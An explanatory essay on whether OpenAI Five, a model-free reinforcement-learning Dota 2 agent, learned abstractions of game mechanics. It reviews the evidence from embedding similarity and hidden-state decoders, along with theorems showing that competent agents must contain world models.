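# Do model-free game-playing agents learn abstractions of game mechanics? The OpenAI Five hypothesis and its evidence

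## OpenAI Five, model-free learning and what counts as an abstraction

OpenAI Five is a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. OpenAI trained it between June 2018 and April 2019, and on 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI gave it no model of how the game works, so it learned from reward by playing against copies of itself. Later that year, three members of the team, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), noted in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the program had kept its skill when the game changed and when it faced human players, who had no part in its training. They hypothesised that this robustness "implied the existence of some learned abstraction of fundamental game mechanics", and that the abstraction let the program adapt to game states it had never seen.

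The hypothesis is that the program's network contained something like the rules of the game, and not just good moves for a huge number of situations. Whether that is right depends on how the program learned, how much it was given ready-made, and what counts as an abstraction.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.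 Many methods also train a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy.

A model-based agent learns or is given a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. A model-free agent learns its policy "directly from experience, without explicitly modeling the environment", in the words of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). A model-free agent may still use a value function to predict future reward as a single number, but its training does not correct the network for wrong guesses about the next state.

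The 2019 hypothesis is more than a truism because standard model-free training doesn't directly reward an agent for representing game mechanics. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such training typically shapes internal representations only insofar as they improve the policy or the value estimate for the current task. If an agent learns a representation of how armour works, it does so because that representation helped it collect reward.

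### The game and the agent

In Dota 2, two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the enemy base's main building, called the ancient. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march in streams towards the enemy base. Heroes collect gold from creeps and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings, so players must guess much of what the enemy is doing. A game lasts about 45 minutes. According to the project's technical report, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the game's logic takes up hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI (2018) wrote when announcing the agent that the code was updated about every two weeks.

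The game runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so it makes about 20,000 decisions a game. At each step it receives about 16,000 values. Berner and colleagues list 1,200 categorical ones (which hero, which item, which spell) and 14,534 that are numbers or yes-or-no flags. The inputs are named game quantities rather than pixels, and for each of 189 units they include its position, its hit points over the last 16 steps, its attack damage and its physical resistance. The designers wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and drawing every frame would have taken many times more computation. This choice matters for the hypothesis because OpenAI Five received health as a number and did not have to discover the concept, as a network working from screen images would.

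The policy is a neural network with about 159 million parameters. It condenses the inputs into one long list of numbers and passes the list to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with 4,096 units that contains 84% of the parameters. The LSTM's hidden state, a set of numbers carried forward from one time step to the next, serves as the agent's working memory. The network computes the value estimate and the probabilities of the available actions from the LSTM's output. On an average step, 8,000 to 80,000 actions are available, depending on the hero. Five copies of the network, with the same parameters but separate hidden states, play the five heroes.

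OpenAI trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). For each batch of recent play, PPO compares the results of actions with the value function's predictions. It then makes the better-than-expected actions more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The network learned through self-play. The current policy played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%, to reduce the risk of forgetting how to beat strategies that its latest opponent no longer used. The network started from random parameters and, according to OpenAI, used neither search nor human replays to get started. OpenAI also randomized many properties of the game during training. When the game or the network changed, OpenAI used what it called surgery to transfer the trained parameters to the new version, then continued training.

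Human knowledge also entered the system in other ways. A win earned 5 points of reward, but the designers used their familiarity with the game to add rewards for gold, experience, health and enemy towers, and a one-point penalty for dying. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to run the courier that delivers purchases. The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so any abstractions it learned came from a simplified version of Dota 2.

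The label "model-free" also needs a small qualification. The network had an extra output that predicted the probability of winning, and its training signal reached the LSTM with a very small weight, for what Berner and colleagues call historical reasons. The label is still accurate, because predicting who will win is different from predicting the next state.

### State, transition or plan

Raiman and colleagues do not define "abstraction", and the word could mean at least three things. It could mean a representation of the current state, in which internal numbers stand for facts about the game, such as that the enemy hero in front is weak enough to die from the next hit. It could mean a transition model, which represents how states change after each action, such as that this hit will reduce the hero's health from 45 points to 5. Or it could mean a plan, an internal commitment to a course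 of action (such as taking the middle tower within the next minute) that guides the agent's choices until it has carried the plan out or dropped it. An agent may have any one of these without the others; for example, a network could track the state of the game in detail and still respond to it by habit.

The term "world model" can refer to a representation of states or to a model of the transitions between them. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, notes that the technical meaning varies across research communities, and its own definition centers on predicting the next state from the current state and an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work. Finding a world model in their sense therefore doesn't show that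 the network can predict what happens next.

The hypothesis requires a learned abstraction in a fairly strict sense. The agent must have an internal variable or rule that represents many different states the same way because the same game mechanic governs them, and it must use that variable or rule when it acts. The abstraction need not be a transition model. For example, a variable for "this hit kills" would qualify if it responded correctly to damage and health for every hero and if the agent's decision to attack depended on it.

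Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function of the raw input would produce it. OpenAI Five received an enemy's health as an input, so reading that health out of the hidden state is not evidence that the agent learned it. Even reading out "damage minus health" would not be evidence, because it is just one input subtracted from another.

### Memorisation and shortcuts

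There are two kinds of rival explanation. One is memorisation, in which the agent stores responses to particular training situations, so it succeeds only in situations that are the same as, or very similar to, ones it has met. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table. It makes no mistakes, but they see no use in saying it has a model of the game.

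A shortcut is a rule that worked in training because of a regularity that need not hold elsewhere. It can cover as many states as an abstraction does, but it depends on that regularity rather than on the game mechanic itself. OpenAI noticed a behaviour of this sort early on. For a time, the agent's inputs left out shrapnel zones, areas where projectiles rain down, which human players can see on their screens. The heroes still learned to walk out of these zones, though not to avoid walking in, because the agent could detect that their health was dropping. It had learned a response to falling health, which works well enough as long as moving away is the right choice, but which a spectator might have mistaken for a concept of shrapnel.

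In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and gave it symbolic game quantities much as OpenAI had done. In Crafter, a player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent faced a diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory, and edited the observation to remove the pickaxe, the visible diamonds or both, leaving everything else unchanged. In 95.6% of the states, the value estimate was highest when the diamond and pickaxe were both present. A value function that merely linked diamonds with reward would rate the diamond highly with or without the pickaxe.

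The same value function also relied on a much cruder cue, giving lower estimates when the inventory was full. Most rewards in Crafter come only once, and a player with many items has usually collected them already. In 89.1% of 10,000 episodes, giving a state a late-game inventory reduced its value, whether the state came from early or late in the episode. This cue is a shortcut, because an agent that started with a full inventory would still have every reward ahead of it.

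The diamond result falls just short of a learned abstraction. Naderi and colleagues tested the value function, which guides training, but not whether the policy uses the same rule to choose actions. Their test states also all come from just before a successful dig, so the rule may not hold in states far from that moment.

### What "never seen" can mean

The hypothesis concerns states the agent has never seen, a phrase as vague as "abstraction". Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three cases with an example from physics. Suppose training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is a new point from the training distribution. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination of familiar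 values. Friction 0.2 is outside the training range.

Dota 2 has counterparts to all of these. An ordinary game state whose exact combination of numbers has never occurred before is a new point from the training distribution. Ten familiar heroes in a line-up that never came up in training are a new combination. A patch that rewrites the armour formula changes a rule, and play under the old formula contains no example of the new one. Kirk and colleagues expect little of standard methods when a test goes beyond the trained range, and see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values". They also think little of testing on held-out random levels when training draws on the full range of levels, since this rules out little besides memorising.

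New points from the training distribution are easy to find. In June 2018, OpenAI said the agent played 180 years of games a day. At that rate, the 180 days of training come to about 8 × 10¹² time steps. But 100 independent yes-or-no values can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways, and OpenAI Five receives 16,000 values. Although these values are far from independent, an exact repeat is next to impossible once a game is under way.

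*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues for a geometric version of the same point. Above about 100 dimensions, a new data point practically never falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape that encloses all of it. With real data, this can happen in fewer dimensions. When a random projection reduced images of handwritten digits to 30 numbers each, essentially none of the 10,000 test digits lay inside the hull of the 50,000 training digits. Networks still classify such digits very well. Any network that can play a whole game competently copes with states it has never met, in this sense, so that ability is not evidence of how the network does it.

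### One mechanic, three ways to get it right

A toy example shows which tests can distinguish stored cases from a rule. An attack kills if its damage is at least equal to the target's health. Health ranges from 1 to 100 and damage from 1 to 50, giving 5,000 pairs, and the attack kills in 1,275 of them. There are three ways to answer whether a given attack kills. A lookup table stores the answer for every training pair and answers "survives", the most common outcome, for any other pair. A nearest-neighbour rule copies the answer of the closest stored pair and breaks ties at random. The stated rule compares damage with health.

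| Test | Lookup table | Nearest neighbour | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random pairs held out | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| Pairs with health and damage both 30 or less held out | 48% | 98% | 100% |
| All pairs with health 1 to 30 held out | 29% | 69% | 100% |
| Armour halves all damage, no relearning | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Armour halves all damage, after two well-chosen attacks | 87% | 87% | 100% |

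The lookup table fails the random test because it misses every kill it has not stored, but nearest neighbour scores almost perfectly. Almost every held-out pair has a stored pair one point away, and that neighbour gives the wrong answer only where damage and health are about equal. In a real game, noise would hide a gap between 99% and 100%. This limits the test's usefulness, because a network that memorises probably smooths between its cases and so resembles nearest neighbour much more than a literal table.

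Testing on new combinations is no better here. When the 900 pairs of low health and low damage are held out, each health and damage value still appears in training as part of other pairs, and the problem happens to be laid out so that the right answer is close by.

Nearest neighbour does much worse when all cases with health 1 to 30 are held out. For a target with 5 health, the closest stored cases now have 31, so nearest neighbour answers "survives" to any attack below 31 damage. It gets 465 of the 1,500 held-out pairs wrong. The result depends on which range is held out. If it is health 51 to 100, where no attack kills, nearest neighbour is back at 98% accuracy.

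After all three methods have trained on all 5,000 pairs, armour is added, so an attack now needs damage of at least twice the target's health. This flips the right answer for 650 pairs. All three methods still give the old answer for every one of those pairs, so the stated rule scores exactly as badly as the table.

The methods differ in how easily they can be corrected. Suppose the rule includes a damage multiplier, so far set to 1. An attack of 50 damage kills a target with 25 health, and another fails to kill a target with 26. The multiplier must then lie between 0.50 and 0.52, and the midpoint, 0.51, gets all 5,000 pairs right. The lookup table has to meet the 650 changed pairs again one at a time. Nearest neighbour does no better while it keeps its old cases, and if it discards them, it learns the new border only as fast as a beginner would. The best test is therefore to compare how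 fast an agent relearns with how fast a learner starting from nothing learns. Fast relearning is evidence of a rule with an adjustable part, but slow relearning might only mean that the rule had no such part.

Dota 2 underwent a similar change. Gamepedia's *Version 7.20* records a new armour formula in that patch, and Dotabuff (2018) calculated that 16 points of armour now halved damage, down from 20. OpenAI moved its agent to the new version in December 2018 and continued training. The network may not have had to relearn anything about armour, however. Its inputs included each unit's physical resistance, and if the game had already applied the new formula when calculating that number, the old rule for when an attack kills would still have been correct.

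## The argument that robustness shows learned abstraction

Raiman and colleagues did not rest their hypothesis on the armour formula or on any other single change to the game. They relied on the agent's overall record, and they give their reasoning in two sentences, which expand into four steps:

1. OpenAI built neither a model of the game nor a hierarchy of goals into the agent.
2. The agent kept its skill when the game changed and when it played against people.
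3. An agent that had only stored responses to particular situations would have lost its skill, because changed rules and human opponents produce situations it had never stored.
4. Training must therefore have produced something more general, and the best candidate is an abstraction of the game's basic mechanics.

Raiman and colleagues never state the claim about stored responses, but the conclusion needs it.

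### Why robustness was unexpected

Many researchers would have expected an agent of this design to fail at Dota 2 even if the game had never changed. A game takes about 20,000 steps, and OpenAI wrote in 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally believed horizons this long would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. In a hierarchical system, one part of the agent might choose a routine that lasts many steps, such as "take the middle tower", and another part would produce the individual moves and attacks. After the match against OG, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had expected to need ideas like this but found that it needed more scale instead. By then the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself.

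The details of training make the long-range play more puzzling. When OpenAI updated the network, it traced the effect of the parameters back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, although the rewards that mattered most came much later. With the agent's discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, a reward 14 minutes in the future counted for 37% of an immediate one. The value function estimates future reward, so training can credit an action for raising that estimate even when the win is half an hour away. Raiman and colleagues asked which internal representations had taken the place of an explicit hierarchy.

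Reward alone could plausibly produce such representations. Naderi and colleagues argue that a value function must take account of how the environment behaves to be effective, so learning to estimate the return also produces an implicit world model, by which they mean one that covers transitions. Li and colleagues mention reports of model-free agents that seem to have internal representations of the world, such as the neural "maps" that Wijmans and colleagues described in navigation agents in 2023. If OpenAI Five learned such representations, it would be a very large example of something researchers have seen in other agents.

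*Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) reports 20 major changes to the agent's inputs and architecture in ten months, and OpenAI kept training the agent after each one. The most striking example of robustness is a cooperative game at the April 2019 event, in which people controlled some of the heroes on the agent's team. In training, copies of the agent had always controlled all five heroes. OpenAI had considered staging such a game the previous August but assumed the agent would need dedicated training for it. The agent got none, and OpenAI was "very surprised this worked as well as it did". An agent that depended on its teammates doing exactly what it would have done should have played badly.

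The claim about stored responses also holds up, at least for a literal lookup table. The 45,000 years of play amount to about 67,000 steps for each of the network's parameters, so the network could not have stored a separate response for every situation it met and had to treat many of them alike. It remains unclear which situations it treated alike, and why.

### An inference to the best explanation

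Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, or abduction. In the textbook version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), one infers that the candidate explanation that best explains the evidence is true. The reasoning is neither deductive nor statistical, because robust play doesn't logically entail an abstraction and nobody has a sample of robust agents with known internals from which to calculate how many contain one.

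An inference to the best explanation can fail even when all its premises are true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two friends have a terrible row and are later seen jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. But if we learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, that conclusion may no longer be justified. Facts about OpenAI Five's training, such as how widely OpenAI varied the game, could weaken the case for abstraction in the same way.

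There is also the danger that the true explanation isn't among the candidates, in which case the inference leads to what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Raiman and colleagues name no candidate but their own, so a reader has to supply the others. At least four deserve a place on the list:

- Training covered so many situations that every new one lay close to an old one, and smoothing between stored cases was enough.
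- The agent used shortcuts that went on working. Retreating when health falls is a good rule under almost any armour formula.
- After a patch, the extra training did the work, and what the network already contained mattered little.
- The agent learned something general that isn't a game mechanic. Berner and colleagues describe an agent that relied heavily on large group battles when it was ahead and concentrated on gathering resources when it was behind. Habits like these could beat human teams under many versions of the rules without representing how damage or armour works.

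An explanation gains credibility when it leads to a discovery it wasn't designed to account for. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. The comparable test for OpenAI Five is to look for the abstraction inside the network. Raiman and colleagues tried this with the network's input vectors and memory.

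### Similar functions, similar vectors

OpenAI Five receives items, actions, heroes and abilities as names. The network stores an embedding for each name, which is a list of numbers (128 for an action) that it looks up whenever the name occurs. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network. Before training, the embeddings of two healing items are no more alike than those of a healing item and a sword.

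Training can change this because the network's later layers use the numbers, not the name. If two items do much the same thing, the network performs well by responding to them similarly, and similar numbers make that easy. Researchers had already seen this effect in networks trained on text, where words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. Raiman and colleagues thought it plausible that the embeddings in OpenAI Five would likewise reflect what the items and actions do.

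They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, or √(a₁² + a₂² + …). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with one healing item at (3, 4), another at (4, 3) and a teleport scroll at (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The two healing items have a cosine of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while the first healing item and the scroll have a cosine of (12 − 12)/25 = 0. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. With 128 numbers, two random vectors are usually close to a right angle, because their cosine averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

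Raiman and colleagues listed pairs they knew to be similar in Dota 2 and tracked the cosine similarity of their vectors during training. At the start, all the pairs were equally dissimilar. After about 5,000 steps, the chosen pairs were noticeably more similar than others, and their similarity kept growing until it levelled off around 30,000 steps. The average over pairs in general stayed near 0.03, which rules out the possibility that training simply pulled all the vectors together.

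This result is the one in the 2019 study that bears most directly on game mechanics. An agent that responds alike to two differently named items because they do the same thing meets part of the definition of a learned abstraction. But an item's embedding is the same in every situation, so it can reflect that two items are alike without representing what either will do to a hero with 45 health. Cosine similarity also doesn't show in what respect two items are alike. They might have similar vectors because the hand-written scripts tend to buy them at the same stage of the game. And since the researchers picked the pairs, it is unclear how many equally similar pairs make no sense to a Dota player.

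### Predicting events from the LSTM's memory

An observer can't always tell from the agent's play whether it is following a plan. Berner and colleagues note that when its heroes attack a tower, the agent may have planned the attack, or it may be opportunistically dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Raiman and colleagues reasoned that the LSTM's memory is one of the few mechanisms that could keep the agent's actions consistent over longer stretches. If the agent makes plans, its hidden state should contain information about future events. Earlier researchers had mostly used linear classifiers to read a game's current state from a network, so predicting the future required a different kind of probe.

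Raiman and colleagues call their probes hidden state decoders. Each is a small fully connected network that makes a prediction from the LSTM's hidden state. Some predict milestones: whether the hero will reach a certain part of the map, whether it will help destroy a certain enemy building, or whether the enemy will destroy a building belonging to the hero's team. Others predict the chance of winning, the hero's wealth rank within its team, or future rewards such as gold and kills. According to Berner and colleagues, errors in these predictions changed only the decoders, except that errors in the win prediction also weakly influenced the LSTM. The hidden state therefore contains the information the other decoders find because that information helped the agent collect reward, or because it accompanied something that did.

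The hard part of training the decoders was finding the right answers, because OpenAI's machines sent data to the optimizers in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, without waiting for a game to finish. If a tower fell a minute later, the slice didn't include the event the decoder was supposed to predict. Raiman and colleagues considered saving whole games and training decoders on them afterwards. They worried that such decoders would generalise poorly or miss how the agent reconsiders its plans, and the approach did not fit OpenAI's continuous training.

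They instead defined labels that can pass from one slice to the next. For a milestone, the label at step t is

yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the milestone occurs on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and shrinks by the factor γ for every step further back. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900. At 0.133 seconds a step, an event 60 seconds away is about 450 steps away, and its label is (1 − 1/900)⁴⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

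| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75 | 0.92 |
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 2,250 | 0.08 |

For rewards, the label is a running sum:

yₜ = γ·yₜ₊₁ + xₜ

The two formulas differ when an event happens more than once. If a hero will earn a reward of 1 in 30 seconds and another in 90 seconds, the reward label is 0.78 + 0.47 = 1.25. If the hero will reach the same spot on the map at those two times, the milestone label is 0.78, because only the nearer event counts. Each milestone label therefore corresponds to one waiting time, but a decoder's prediction is harder to interpret. An output of 0.61 could mean that the event is certain to happen in a minute or that it has a 61% chance of happening right away. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these outputs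 as calibrated probabilities.

When a slice ends before the event, its labels are computed from the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice. Suppose a tower falls 60 seconds after the start of a slice, which is 26 seconds after its end. A perfect decoder would output 0.81 at the end of the slice. Discounting over 256 steps multiplies this by 0.75, so the start of the slice gets the correct label, 0.61. A poorly trained decoder might output 0.20 instead, which would make the label 0.15. Such errors shrink because some slices do contain the fall of a tower. Those slices improve the decoder's predictions for the moments just before the fall, which are used to label the preceding slices, so accurate labels gradually spread back through the game. OpenAI Five's value function learned in much the same way.

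### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play. They converted each output into a yes-or-no forecast, using a threshold they had chosen on 4,000 other games. They measured recall, which is the share of actual events that the decoders forecast, and F1, which combines recall with the share of forecasts that came true. For buildings that the agent's own team would destroy, performance peaked around version 10,000 of the agent. For buildings that the enemy would destroy, both measures kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000. Longer training also let the decoders forecast events correctly further in advance.

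These versions almost certainly belong to Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch on the final version of the game after retiring OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues attribute the win predictions of versions 0 to 56,000 to Rerun, and OpenAI Five's own version count had passed 220,000. They rate Rerun's skill at about 210 points at version 15,000 and 258 at version 54,000, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent therefore forecast its own team's objectives best while it was still much weaker than it eventually became. Later versions may not have planned any less, because stronger opponents defend their towers better, and a forecast turns out wrong when they repel the attack.

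Predicting the enemy's objectives is different from predicting the agent's own, because the agent does not plan them. In self-play, though, the enemy is a current or older version of the same network that sees a different part of the map. The agent's forecasts of enemy attacks may have improved because it got better at inferring what hidden heroes were doing or judging which towers were vulnerable, or because the enemy shared the agent's habits.

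In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later it was about to destroy them. By then the decoders also predicted that it would destroy towers inside the enemy base, and it attacked those 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. OpenAI Five reached it 27 seconds later, and by then the decoders also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack.

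Berner and colleagues describe another attack from the first game. Two of the agent's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, attacked a tower at the bottom of the map, and the forecast chance that they would help destroy it increased. OG's heroes chased them away, and the forecast fell back to zero. Half a minute later, creeps destroyed the tower anyway. The forecast was trained to predict whether the two heroes would help destroy the tower, not whether the tower would fall. Its drop fits an agent that abandoned a plan, but it also fits one that had been attacking opportunistically until the enemy arrived.

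It is less clear how far ahead the agent plans, if it does. Raiman and colleagues write in their abstract of planning towards subgoals "minutes before they are executed", but in their conclusion they give a range of 30 to 90 seconds. The shorter range fits their examples better. In the OG games, each successful forecast came less than a minute before the team reached or attacked the tower, and the maps of these forecasts show only what the decoders predicted within 60 seconds.

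The kill and death decoders tracked individual fights. In one sequence, the death prediction spiked when enemies attacked a hero, then fell as the hero narrowly escaped. In another, the kill prediction rose as two heroes closed in on an enemy. The win prediction moved with larger events. In the first game against OG, it dropped after about 5 minutes, when the human team killed several of the agent's heroes. It reached 95% after about 18 minutes, when the agent's team killed three human heroes in a row.

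Berner and colleagues also had successive versions of Rerun predict the winner while replaying this game. Version 5,000, still a weak player, already predicted roughly who was ahead, and later versions converged on the predictions of the agent that had played the game. The two agents had learned from separate sets of games, so their agreement suggests that the win predictions reflect the game rather than chance features of one training run.

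### Plans and mechanics

The tower forecasts are evidence about the agent's plans, and even there a correct forecast has two possible explanations. The hidden state may encode a plan to attack the tower, or it may only encode the current state of the game, since five healthy heroes walking towards an undefended tower will probably attack it.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same ambiguity in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions from the current state and action, with or without the agent's internal activations. Including the activations moderately improved predictions for both model-free agents they tested, one of which was of a type that usually does poorly at games that need planning. They consider two explanations, that the activations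 store plans or that they are easier to learn from than the raw state, and leave the choice between them to future work.

The activations did not help to predict whether these two agents would step on a randomly chosen square. Chung and colleagues suggest this was probably because the square had no effect on reward. The decoders for OpenAI Five were mostly trained to predict rewarded events, such as destroying an enemy tower, which earned the agent 2.25 to 4.5 points, compared with 5 for winning. The decoders' success is therefore a poor guide to how much information the hidden state contains about unrewarded parts of the game.

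Forecasts of kills and deaths are more closely tied to mechanics, because whether a hero survives depends on damage, armour, health and speed. The win prediction also has some bearing on mechanics, because OpenAI used it to choose heroes. At the start, games differ mainly in which heroes are on each team, so the predicted chance of winning estimates how well one line-up does against another. OpenAI calculated it for all 4,900,896 ways of forming two teams from 17 heroes. In an early test in August 2018, an audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for the agent. OpenAI reported that the agent's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before the game and rose to 17% at one point before it lost.

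However, good estimates of line-ups don't require an abstraction. At 45 minutes a game, 45,000 years of play would be enough to try each of these line-ups about a hundred times. The estimates also measure how well the agent plays a hero, which isn't the same as representing how the hero works. Berner and colleagues found that the agent placed a low value on Earthshaker, contrary to the usual opinion of human players. The agent had trouble with the geometry of the hero's Fissure ability, so Earthshaker did worse than other heroes in its training games.

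None of the decoders targeted a rule that a patch had changed. If the learning curves are Rerun's, they also describe an agent that trained on a single version of the game, whereas the evidence of robustness comes from an agent that trained across several. To connect the decoder results to robustness, researchers would have to examine the same network before and after a patch. For example, they could check whether an item's embedding moves towards those of its new equivalents after a patch changes what the item does.

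## Proofs about what a competent agent must know of its environment

Raiman and colleagues inferred an abstraction from OpenAI Five's performance and then looked for signs of it inside the network. A proof could make the inference safer by showing that every agent that performs well enough must contain information about how its environment works. Good enough performance would then establish that a network contains this information, even if nobody has examined it.

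The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). Many people read it as showing that every good controller of a system must have a model of that system. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the theorem establishes only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state. For example, a heater that never switches off is a fixed function of the temperature, even though it doesn't model anything.

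### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more specific result for agents in a controlled Markov process. Such a process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities never change, the agent sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

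The agent receives goals instead of rewards. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, on the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in it. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

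The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to some depth n. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

Theorem 1 states that the agent's choices then determine every transition probability P, with an error of at most

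√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one (δ = 0.5), the limit at depth 101 rises to 0.10, so a mediocre agent with a long horizon still reveals a lot about its environment. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about events that rare.

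In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of bets. Suppose a spell stuns its target with probability 0.3, and the observer wants to infer this number from the agent's choices. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals: get at most r stuns in ten casts, or get more than r. The agent's first action commits it to one of them.

| r | Chance of at most r stuns | Chance of more than r stuns | Choice of a perfect agent | Choice if δ = 0.5 |
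|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than 1 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than 2 | either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most 3 | either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most 4 | at most 4 |

The observer raises r until the agent switches to "at most". A perfect agent switches at 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet as long as it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which puts the probability between 0.2 and 0.4. With more casts, the share of stuns varies less and the estimate becomes more precise, which is why competence at longer goals reveals more about the environment.

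Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions and 2,000 transition probabilities. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error was roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the average failure rate stayed within 4%. The theorem's conditions seem stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

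The theorem does not apply to agents with a short enough horizon. Theorem 2 shows that when an agent's goals all lie one step ahead, even perfect behaviour puts no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to succeed, which it can do without representing how likely success is. This exception probably does not apply to OpenAI Five, since its training gave substantial weight to rewards many minutes away.

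### Adapting to a changed environment

In the 2025 theorem, the goals vary and the environment stays the same. OpenAI Five kept one objective while the game changed, which is closer to the earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. That theorem concerns an agent that has a single utility function and must make good decisions after its environment changes.

Suppose the environment can be described as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a table of probabilities for every variable given its causes. An intervention sets a variable to a new value or shifts its existing one, for instance by adding 10 to it. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one occurs with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. If an agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions determine, in almost all environments, every arrow and probability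 among the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, an observer can recover an approximate network, which may lack weak causal links.

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* gives an example with two yes-or-no variables, A and B. The agent earns 1 for guessing A correctly. When B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, which is the number the observer wants to learn. The observer announces that B will be set to 0 with probability q, and that otherwise A will be set to 1. Guessing 0 succeeds with probability 0.7q, while guessing 1 succeeds with probability 0.3q + (1 − q). These are equal at q = 5/7, so a perfect agent changes its guess there. From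 that value of q, the observer can calculate 1/(2q) = 0.7.

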